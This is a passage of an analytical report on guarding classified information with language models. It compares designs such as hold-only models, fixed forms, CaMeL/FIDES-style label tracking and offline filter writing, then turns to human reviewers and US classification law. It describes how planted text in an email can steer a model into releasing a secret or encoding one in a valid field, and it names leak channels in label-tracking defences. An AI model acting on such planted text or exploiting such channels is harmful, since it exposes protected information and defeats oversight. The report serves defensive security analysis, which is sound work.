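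An attacker can also leak a secret through a valid field. Suppose the place field accepts any square on the map, and another paragraph of the report gives the square where a national patrol is hiding. Text planted in the email could make the model report flooding in that square. The result would look like an ordinary flood warning to the checking program, but whoever planted the text could read the patrol's position from it. Hostile content can therefore cause a release in this design, but only of information that fits in the form.

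The checking program is short and its rules are exact, so evaluators could give it high assurance. Officials could review all 32,768 possible forms before the guard goes into service, but they could not tell from the words alone whether each would be safe to send. "Mines, north bridge" reveals nothing on most days, but after a cloudy night it may suggest that the information came from an aircraft with radar. Officials would therefore have to decide which kinds of statement may cross regardless of circumstances.

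In return, the coalition could get routine warnings within seconds, even when an analyst wrote them in prose. But unusual details, such as a ford being safe only for light vehicles, would not reach the drivers unless someone had provided a field for them.

### Separating the plan from untrusted text

The third design keeps hostile text away from the model that decides what to do and tracks where each piece of information came from. Its best-known example is CaMeL, a defence for AI agents that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain how it works in *CaMeLoT* (2026).

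CaMeL uses two models, an arrangement that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads only the trusted user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the plan. When the plan needs a fact from an untrusted document, the interpreter passes the document to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter tags this value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each action, such as sending an email, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags and allows or denies the action.

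Suppose the analyst asks such a system to send the coalition any road warning in today's report. The plan is to fetch the report, have the quarantined model extract the warning, and send the result. The contractor's email cannot add a step or change the recipient, because the privileged model never reads it. The email may still change what the quarantined model extracts, but the extracted text inherits the report's national-eyes-only restriction, so the policy blocks the transfer.

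FIDES, from Microsoft, also tracks labels for secrecy and trustworthiness. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define how labels combine. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, then the readers of anything a model derives from *x* and *y* are

*R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

A summary of a coalition document and a national one takes the stricter label, so it is for national readers only. Anything a model derives even partly from untrusted text counts as untrusted. FIDES stores restricted or untrusted results in variables, which the planning model can pass on without reading. The planner can also have a quarantined model answer a question with only "true" or "false". A policy may accept that answer even if it came from untrusted text, because one bit is too small to contain a command.

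Researchers have tested these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while planted text tries to divert it:

| System and test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o | 152 | 70–99%, depending on the task set | Costa and colleagues |
| FIDES with policies, GPT-4o | 0 | 41–59%, depending on the task set | Costa and colleagues |
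| CaMeL, all task sets | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) | *SecureClaw* |
| CaMeL without policies, banking, GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 (67%) | Garby and colleagues |
| CaMeL with policies, banking, GPT-5.2 | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (38%) | Garby and colleagues |
| Randori, banking, GPT-5.2 | 2 of 432 | 36 of 48 (75%) | Garby and colleagues |

The full CaMeL run comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system. The banking results come from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) by Garby, Gordon and Sands, who built Randori. For FIDES, the benchmark counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that they were not real.

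The attack rates are low partly because agents do less. In tests for *MetaPermit* (2026), 5,581 CaMeL runs resisted an attack but were of no use to the user. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls and then wrote an ordinary message instead of continuing. The model in those tests often failed to write the program that CaMeL needs, so a more capable model might do better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adds that someone must document the output format of every tool in advance. This modest, one-time job is necessary because the privileged model has to write code for output it has not seen.

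### Successors to CaMeL and FIDES

Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's label tracking that could leak secrets. CaMeL restricts a variable if a secret causes the program to change it, but not if a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged, so the unchanged variable can reveal the secret. CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop that its tracking doesn't cover. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so a program that keeps retrying could extract all of it.

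Garby and colleagues responded with an interpreter whose label tracking they verified in Lean, a proof-checking language. They proved that secret inputs cannot affect public outputs, apart from what an observer might learn from whether the program finishes. Randori, the agent they built on the interpreter, completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. This is partly because Randori can mark some untrusted data as acceptable while writing its plan, before it reads any outside text.

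Both successful attacks against Randori involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, so the agent did what the user asked but with false information. CaMeL and FIDES have similar limits, which Garby and colleagues regard as inherent in tracking where information goes without judging what it means.

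CaMeLoT, the successor to CaMeL from Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before it runs. It converts the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that searches every possible path through them. A guard's owner could require that every path to the release step go through review first. In a test with seven unsafe plans for handling a cyberattack, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this because they chose rules that CaMeL cannot naturally express. CaMeLoT leaves most checks on who may read a value to CaMeL, because the answer may not be known until the plan runs.

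### Why tracked labels do not settle declassification

A label records where information came from and who may read it. Anything derived from a Secret report is also labeled Secret, even the sentence "Drivers should use the ford". A person or program must lower that label before the warning can go to the coalition, and tracking labels doesn't help determine whether the sentence reveals how the government found the mines.

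Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, extended FIDES so that the agent can ask a person to vouch for a piece of untrusted data. Their agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions on AgentDojo. They considered also letting it ask a person to lower the secrecy of data, but left this out because the right answer depends so much on the situation. They preferred to have a person approve each action.

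Other systems make the exception as narrow as possible. In Kravchenko and colleagues' APPA, an approval applies to one exact action, such as sending a particular text to a particular recipient. Each approval works once, and the source keeps its label. Zhang's system has a similar one-time release that a person must grant. An attacker therefore cannot get approval for one message and use it to send another. APPA blocked every attack in 1,320 test runs and completed 64 to 91 per cent of its tasks.

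But the approval in APPA can come from a fixed rule, a person or a second language model. If a model reads the text and approves the release, the guard again depends on a judgment that hostile text may influence. Tracking can help prevent attackers from controlling when a release happens (Costa and colleagues describe one of their policies as a form of robust declassification), but it does not ensure that the approval is correct.

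FIDES's exception for small answers raises the same difficulty. Garby and colleagues point out that nobody can tell on any given run whether an accepted value is a harmless downgrade or a leak. Costa and colleagues did not use the exception in their benchmark. FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data, so an observer may learn something from the agent's choice of actions.

Evaluators would have to verify the interpreter, the policies and every permitted exception, and someone would have to ensure the starting labels are right. The design is most useful where reliable markings already exist. If authors mark each paragraph, a model could collect the coalition-releasable paragraphs about one road and summarise them while the tracking keeps national-only text out of the summary. The design would not help with paragraphs that are mismarked or unmarked.

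### A model that writes filters offline

The fourth design is the rule-writing role, in which the model never reads the guard's traffic. It could draft word lists, schemas (precise descriptions of the permitted fields), parsers or filter code. Before the guard uses a draft, people review it, and software tests it or tries to prove it correct.

If the model only drafts the filter and does not process the traffic itself, hostile text in the traffic cannot steer it. An attacker would have to influence the draft through a sample document or the model's training, and checking the draft can catch some of the resulting faults before the filter handles any secrets. Senders can still get past the finished filter by rewording a secret, as they can with current filters.

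Formal proof provides the strongest check on the code. According to *AlgoVeri* (2026), a verified program has a specification of what the program must do, an implementation, and the material needed to prove that one satisfies the other. For a word-list filter with list *W*, the specification could be that for every text *t*,

hold(*t*) ⇔ some *w* in *W* occurs in *t*.

A separate program checks the proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the code. If the code contained a hidden exception for an odd phrase, the proof would fail.

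Language models have become useful for writing verified programs, although their success depends heavily on the task and the programming language. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), they succeeded on 82.2 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44.2 per cent in Verus and 26.8 per cent in Lean. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken.

Programs can pass verification at a high rate even when their proofs establish very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for simple coding tasks using an earlier team's method. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs on one benchmark. Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a separately stated requirement, and 94.7 per cent contained no statement of what the output should be. The verifier had checked other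 properties, such as whether the program finishes. Vempaty and colleagues blame how researchers report such results rather than the method, which never asked for a full specification. They also note that a program can fail their test and still contain a meaningful requirement.

A specification can also be too weak. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Similarly, a filter that passes everything would satisfy a specification that only requires the answer to be "hold" or "pass".

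Vempaty and colleagues had first used their test in their own system, which rejects any program whose proof does not refer to a stated requirement. Of the programs it verified, 11.5 per cent on one benchmark and 14.8 per cent on another still failed hidden tests, most likely because many of the specifications did not capture what the task required. On the second benchmark, a set of coding-contest problems, 7.8 per cent of the system's attempts succeeded from start to finish. The best previously published result was 5.5 per cent, from GPT-5.5.

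One remedy is to turn the specification into a runnable test and try it on answers known to be right or wrong. A guard's engineers could write paragraphs that the filter must hold and check whether the specification would let any of them through. This would expose some omissions, but it has the same limits as any testing with examples.

The remaining gap is between the specification and the classification guide. A proof can show that a filter finds every listed codeword, but not that HERON belongs on the list or that the list covers everything the guide protects. Nobody has a formal version of the guide to prove a filter against, so better provers will not close this gap.

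The gap between what a proof establishes and what the guard's owner wants is much smaller for fixed formats such as position reports, because there the owner mostly wants the parser to enforce the rules for each field. A model could save months of skilled work on such parsers and on the program that checks a fixed form. AFRL describes its rules-based guard X-ARBITOR as a framework for rapidly deploying inspection and sanitisation capabilities. A guard of that kind might accept new filters without a complete redesign, but free prose would still need a reviewer.

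### The designs compared

The first row of the table describes a guard in which the model decides alone, without any of these limits.

| Design | Can hostile content cause a release? | What must evaluators verify? | What benefit remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides alone | Yes. Text in an item can change the verdict on that item. | The model's judgement on every possible input, which nobody can do at present | Fast decisions on free prose |
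| Hold-only model | No, provided the other checks stay as strict as before. It can cause false holds, and a missing item may reveal something. | The model's isolation and the short program that combines the answers | Some secrets that other filters miss, but no time saved |
| Fixed form | Yes, within the form. An attacker may choose allowed values that are false or that encode a secret. | The checking program, the lists of allowed values and the limit on total traffic | Fast routine warnings without unusual detail |
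| Tracked labels | Not while the labels stand. Once a label can be lowered, it depends on who or what approves the change. | The interpreter, the policies, the starting labels and every exception | Automated work with text that already has reliable markings |
| Model writes filters offline | Not by steering the model through the traffic. Senders can still reword a secret to get past the filter. | That each filter meets its specification, and that the specification reflects the guide | Faster development of parsers and rules, with little help for free prose |

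## Human reviewers, legal authority and responsibility for a release

Most designs that limit what a model can do leave some decisions for a person to approve, such as lifting a hold or lowering a label. How much protection this adds depends on what the reviewer reads and whether they read it before the item crosses between domains.

### Before or after the release

The guard in the earlier example handles 100,000 items a day, 500 of them sensitive. Its model catches 99 per cent of the sensitive items and wrongly holds 1 per cent of the rest. If people read every item before release, they have a chance to catch any of the model's mistakes, including the five sensitive items it would have passed. At five minutes an item, the agency would need more than 1,000 reviewers.

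If people read only the items the model holds or scores with low confidence, 16 reviewers are enough. They can release the 995 harmless items that the model held by mistake, but they never see the five sensitive items it passed. Such reviewers would also have missed the 346 cables that the State Department's model wrongly declassified in its 1997 test, because the model had scored them with high confidence.

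The agency could also let the guard release whatever the model passes and have people read a sample afterwards. About ten reviewers could read 1,000 of the day's 98,510 releases. They would find a missed secret roughly once every 20 days, by which time about 100 missed secrets would have crossed. Sampling can still expose a repeated fault, such as the model passing every report about a new sensor. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) already requires agencies to review representative samples of their classification actions regularly and to authorise officials to correct mistakes.

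A reviewer can release a wrongly held message after some delay, but cannot undo the disclosure of a secret that coalition officers have already read. The order's rules on reclassification reflect how hard it is to take information back. After an agency has declassified information and released it to the public, it may reclassify it only if the agency head approves personally in writing and the agency can recover the information "without bringing undue attention" to it. Information that leaks without authority stays legally classified, but that status does not remove the copies people already have.

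### The Glasgow experiment

The most relevant controlled evidence on assisted reviewers is a University of Glasgow study, *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020). Eight people searched British government documents for personal information and for material that could damage international relations. They had a background in politics or international relations and knew freedom-of-information law, but they were not professional reviewers. Each read three batches of 20 documents. Government experts had already judged five documents in each batch to be sensitive.

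Participants had no help with one batch. With the other two, they saw a prediction of "sensitive" or "not sensitive" above each document before they read it. The researchers simulated the classifier to control its accuracy. In one of these two batches, all its predictions were correct. In the other, it flagged three of the five sensitive documents and wrongly flagged three of the 15 others. Participants knew that predictions could be wrong, but not how often.

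The table adds up the results for all eight people. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sensitive documents judged correctly and the share of harmless documents judged correctly, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

| Predictions | Sensitive documents caught | Harmless documents cleared | Balanced accuracy | Words read per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 40 | 82 of 120 | 0.50 | 151 |
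| Partly correct | 23 of 40 | 96 of 120 | 0.69 | 260 |
| All correct | 34 of 40 | 93 of 120 | 0.80 | 244 |

Predictions made the participants faster and more accurate. McDonald and colleagues suggest that governments could recruit less experienced reviewers, give them predictions to help, and leave the riskier documents to experts.

The participants appear to have added little to the classifier's overall accuracy. By themselves, the partly correct predictions would have caught 24 of the 40 sensitive documents and cleared 96 of the 120 harmless ones, almost exactly what the participants achieved with them. Some participants did overrule the classifier. Two of them caught four of their five sensitive documents, so each must have found at least one that it had missed. Three others caught only two, so each must have dismissed at least one correct warning.

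Participants cleared six of the 40 sensitive documents even when every prediction was right. This is a problem for a hold-only model if reviewers can lift its holds. If reviewers at the imaginary guard wrongly lifted correct holds at the same rate, 15 per cent, they would release about 74 of the 495 sensitive items the model catches each day, compared with the five it misses.

Cleared specialists should do better than these participants. Some of the six may also have been reasonable disagreements, since a single expert supplied the reference answer for each document. In an earlier study by the same group, pairs of experts who reviewed 150 documents had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So trained reviewers disagree fairly often about sensitive text, at least under British disclosure rules.

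Participants read about as fast with the partly correct predictions as with the perfect ones, so an agency cannot infer from faster reading that its model is reliable. The instructions also made it easier to agree that a document was harmless, because participants only had to write a short comment to clear a document but were supposed to find and highlight the sensitive text to mark it as sensitive.

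Two features of the experiment probably made the task easier than a guard reviewer's. A quarter of the documents were sensitive, compared with one in 200 in the guard example, and people may search less carefully when they rarely find anything. The researchers also placed the classifier's errors largely at random, while a real model may fail on the same subtle passages that people find difficult. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a language model used as a doctor's second reader improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases as the doctor.

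*The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (2019) describes a classifier that learns from the reviewer's judgements as the review proceeds. If the reviewer accepts a wrong prediction, the classifier trains on its own error as if it were correct.

### Over-reliance on advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A guard reviewer who misses a secret because the model did not flag it makes an error of omission.

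The closest military experiment tested only errors of commission. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public of about the same age. Participants had ten seconds or less to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

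In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, knowledge of AI and other differences. The unadjusted figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are lower because they are shares of all trials, including those with correct advice. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain why the cadets did better, though they cannot prove it with this study design.

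This result is encouraging, but it transfers only partly to cleared reviewers. The cadets committed to an answer before seeing any advice, and they could check the aircraft's features against a simple guide. A reviewer may see the model's suggestion first, and has no picture to compare with the sentence about the cloud. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested. Reviewers at a guard would know that their model had passed a laboratory assessment, but that assessment may have tested only its isolation from the other filters, not its judgement.

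Experts can also follow wrong advice from an AI system. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25 per cent of a sample. They changed their answer to match an AI system's advice in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of these they corrected a mistake, but in 38 they abandoned a correct answer. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but when they followed it under time pressure, their errors were larger.

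Adding a person does not always improve on the model. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials in which doctors used language models. In a 2026 trial, doctors did better with a model's help than with conventional resources, whether the model's opinion came before or after their own, but they were not clearly better than the model alone. However, the model in such trials was not under attack, and the risk of attack is one of the main reasons for having a person at a guard.

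A more accurate model may make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Frequent false alarms can instead lead people to ignore a system. About two-thirds of the holds at the imaginary guard are false, so its reviewers would reasonably expect each hold to be a mistake and might lift a correct one out of habit.

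One remedy is to make reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this kind of "cognitive forcing" reduces over-reliance, but *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial in which it did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. Making reviewers decide first also loses most of the time the model would save, because they have to read the whole item. Training people to recognise a model's typical failures has had mixed results, according to *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025).

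The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An agency would therefore have to measure it among its own reviewers. It could insert test items containing known secrets into their queue and count how many they approve, with the guard set to block those items regardless of the reviewers' decisions.

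### Explanations from a steered model

A model could give a written reason for each suggestion. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. At a guard, how easy the check is depends on the model's answer. If the model holds paragraph seven, it can point to the sentence about the cloud and the guide's entry on the aircraft's sensors, and a reviewer can compare the two in a minute. If it says the paragraph contains nothing protected, the reviewer must read all of it to check.

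Export control has a similar problem. IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, a policy brief on deciding which export rules apply to a product, argues that checking a classification takes as much effort as making one. A model therefore saves no labour if a person must review its answers, and it is useful for this task only if it is at least as reliable as a licensing officer.

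Suppose text in the contractor's email makes the model pass paragraph seven with the explanation that the time and cloud cover came from a public weather bulletin. The explanation sounds specific and plausible, so a hurried reviewer may not look for the bulletin. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research showing that people are especially likely to skip such checks under a heavy mental load.

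Explaining a hold is safer than explaining a release, but it can still mislead the reviewer. The email might make the model justify a correct hold by citing an innocent sentence about herons. The reviewer would see that this reason was baseless, lift the hold and release a secret contained elsewhere in the paragraph. A guard can reduce these risks by showing explanations only for holds, having an ordinary program confirm that every quoted passage and guide entry exists, and marking text that came from outside. The reviewer still has to read the item itself before lifting a hold.

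### Who may decide

American rules assign the decisions behind a release to particular people. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system, confirmed in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that Executive Order 13526 still defined the rules in August 2026. The federal regulation 32 CFR Part 2001 gives agencies more detailed instructions for applying the order.

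Under the order, an original classification authority must be "an individual authorized in writing". Suppose a report reveals for the first time that an aircraft can detect mines through cloud, and no classification guide covers this. An analyst without original authority must protect the information and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A model could detect that no guide covers the information, but it could not make the classification decision. Even if ACME becomes the reference for original decisions, an authorised official would still have to make them unless the rules change.

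The power to downgrade or declassify information belongs to the official who originally classified it, a successor or supervisor with original classification authority, or someone with written declassification authority. If a record contains another agency's information, that agency may have to review it before declassification. ISOO (2026) calls this a referral.

Paragraph seven needs no downgrade, but someone must still decide which foreign governments may see it. In American practice, a foreign disclosure officer or another official with delegated authority makes that decision under disclosure policy. Even if a model correctly labels the paragraph Secret, the label does not establish that every coalition member may read it.

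Officials responsible for the networks decide whether to authorise the guard. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, reports that a June 2026 policy named the NSA's director as national manager for national security systems, a role that involves overseeing security across government, not approving individual documents. An official who authorises a guard accepts the risk of a connection and a set of rules, usually without seeing any of the items that will cross. If a model makes the release decisions, that authorisation may be the closest any person comes to approving a particular item.

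### Whether a model can classify derivatively

A language model can do much of the work of derivative classification, but the order assigns the marking to "persons", who must be identified by name and position, or by a personal identifier, for each action. They must also complete training at least every two years, or they lose their authority to apply markings until they do.

The most natural reading of the order is that a model's output is a draft that becomes a derivative classification decision when an identified and trained person adopts it. The order does not forbid software assistance or specify how closely that person must read the document. An official might reasonably take responsibility for a program that puts the same marking on thousands of identical sensor reports, because they know in advance what it will do. But an official who signs for a language model's labels without reading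 the documents is vouching for judgements that nobody can fully predict.

In March 2026, ISOO issued Notice 2026-01, which gives guidance on using AI with classified information. The notice acknowledges that agencies often adopt AI faster than the government can develop guidance and policies for managing its risks. A formal ruling on when a person has adopted a model's label would help agencies and reviewers.

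The order also limits how cautious a labelling model may be. If there is significant doubt about the right level, the lower level applies, and if there is significant doubt about whether to classify information at all, it stays unclassified. An agency that marked every doubtful paragraph Secret to lower its model's miss rate would be working against this rule. A temporary hold avoids the conflict because it does not change the marking.

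### Who answers for a wrong release

If a reviewer approves the sentence about the cloud and it reaches the coalition, the reviewer could face sanctions under the order. These apply to officials and contractors who disclose properly classified information "knowingly, willfully, or negligently" to unauthorised people. They include reprimand, suspension without pay, dismissal and loss of access to classified information, none of which can apply to a model.

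The reviewer may have been negligent, particularly if the secret was obvious and the document was logged as open for five seconds. But the mistake could also have started with an analyst who marked the paragraph wrongly, an official who approved a vague guide, or a manager who gave the reviewer 1,000 items to read in a day. If the guard released the item without a reviewer, investigators would look at the people who configured and authorised the guard. The order has no rule for dividing the blame when each of them relied on the model.

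The prospect of blame may also lead reviewers to agree with the model, whether it recommends a hold or a release. A reviewer who wrongly lifts a hold has overruled a warning, while one who follows the model's advice to release can point to that advice. To judge reviewers fairly, the agency needs a record of the model's version and instructions, what it recommended, what the reviewer saw, and whether the reviewer decided before seeing the recommendation.

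### The dispute over volume

At a meeting in June 2024, officials presented both sides of the argument about human review to the Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB), which advises the US government on declassification. PIDB's *Public Meeting Highlights Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Modernizing Declassification* (2024) describes the meeting. Timothy Kootz of the State Department said the number of cables made human review unsustainable. Two speakers on the Pentagon's project defended the people-centred approach in the slides from ARLIS, in which technology "will never supplant humans, but could augment them".

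The two sides were closer in practice, differing mainly over how much a person has to read. The State Department had deliberately kept people in its process, and ARLIS wanted to automate exemptions that depend on single keywords.

The reasons for keeping people central to release decisions are partly legal, since the order gives authority to individuals and allows them to be punished for misusing it. They are also practical, because a specialist may know that a government announced the aircraft yesterday, or that a harmless-looking date would identify a source. But specialists can apply that knowledge only to text they have read, and agencies already fail to keep up. ISOO reported in August 2026 that more than 1,200 appeals were waiting for the panel that hears classification disputes, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline to respond.

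Under the order, automatic declassification at 25 years applies "whether or not the records have been reviewed", unless an agency has exempted the information. This is a good precedent for automation in archives but a weak one for a guard, because the trigger is a date, which nobody can change by writing something in the document, and because a guard can hold an item until someone has read it.

A guard's owner also has to deal with the volume, because holding every item would leave the coalition's drivers without their warning. Even if cleared reviewers sped up as much as the Glasgow participants did with partly correct predictions, the imaginary guard would need about 600 of them to read every item. An agency with 50 reviewers could send them all 100,000 items, but they would have about 14 seconds for each, and the log would still show that a person had approved every release.
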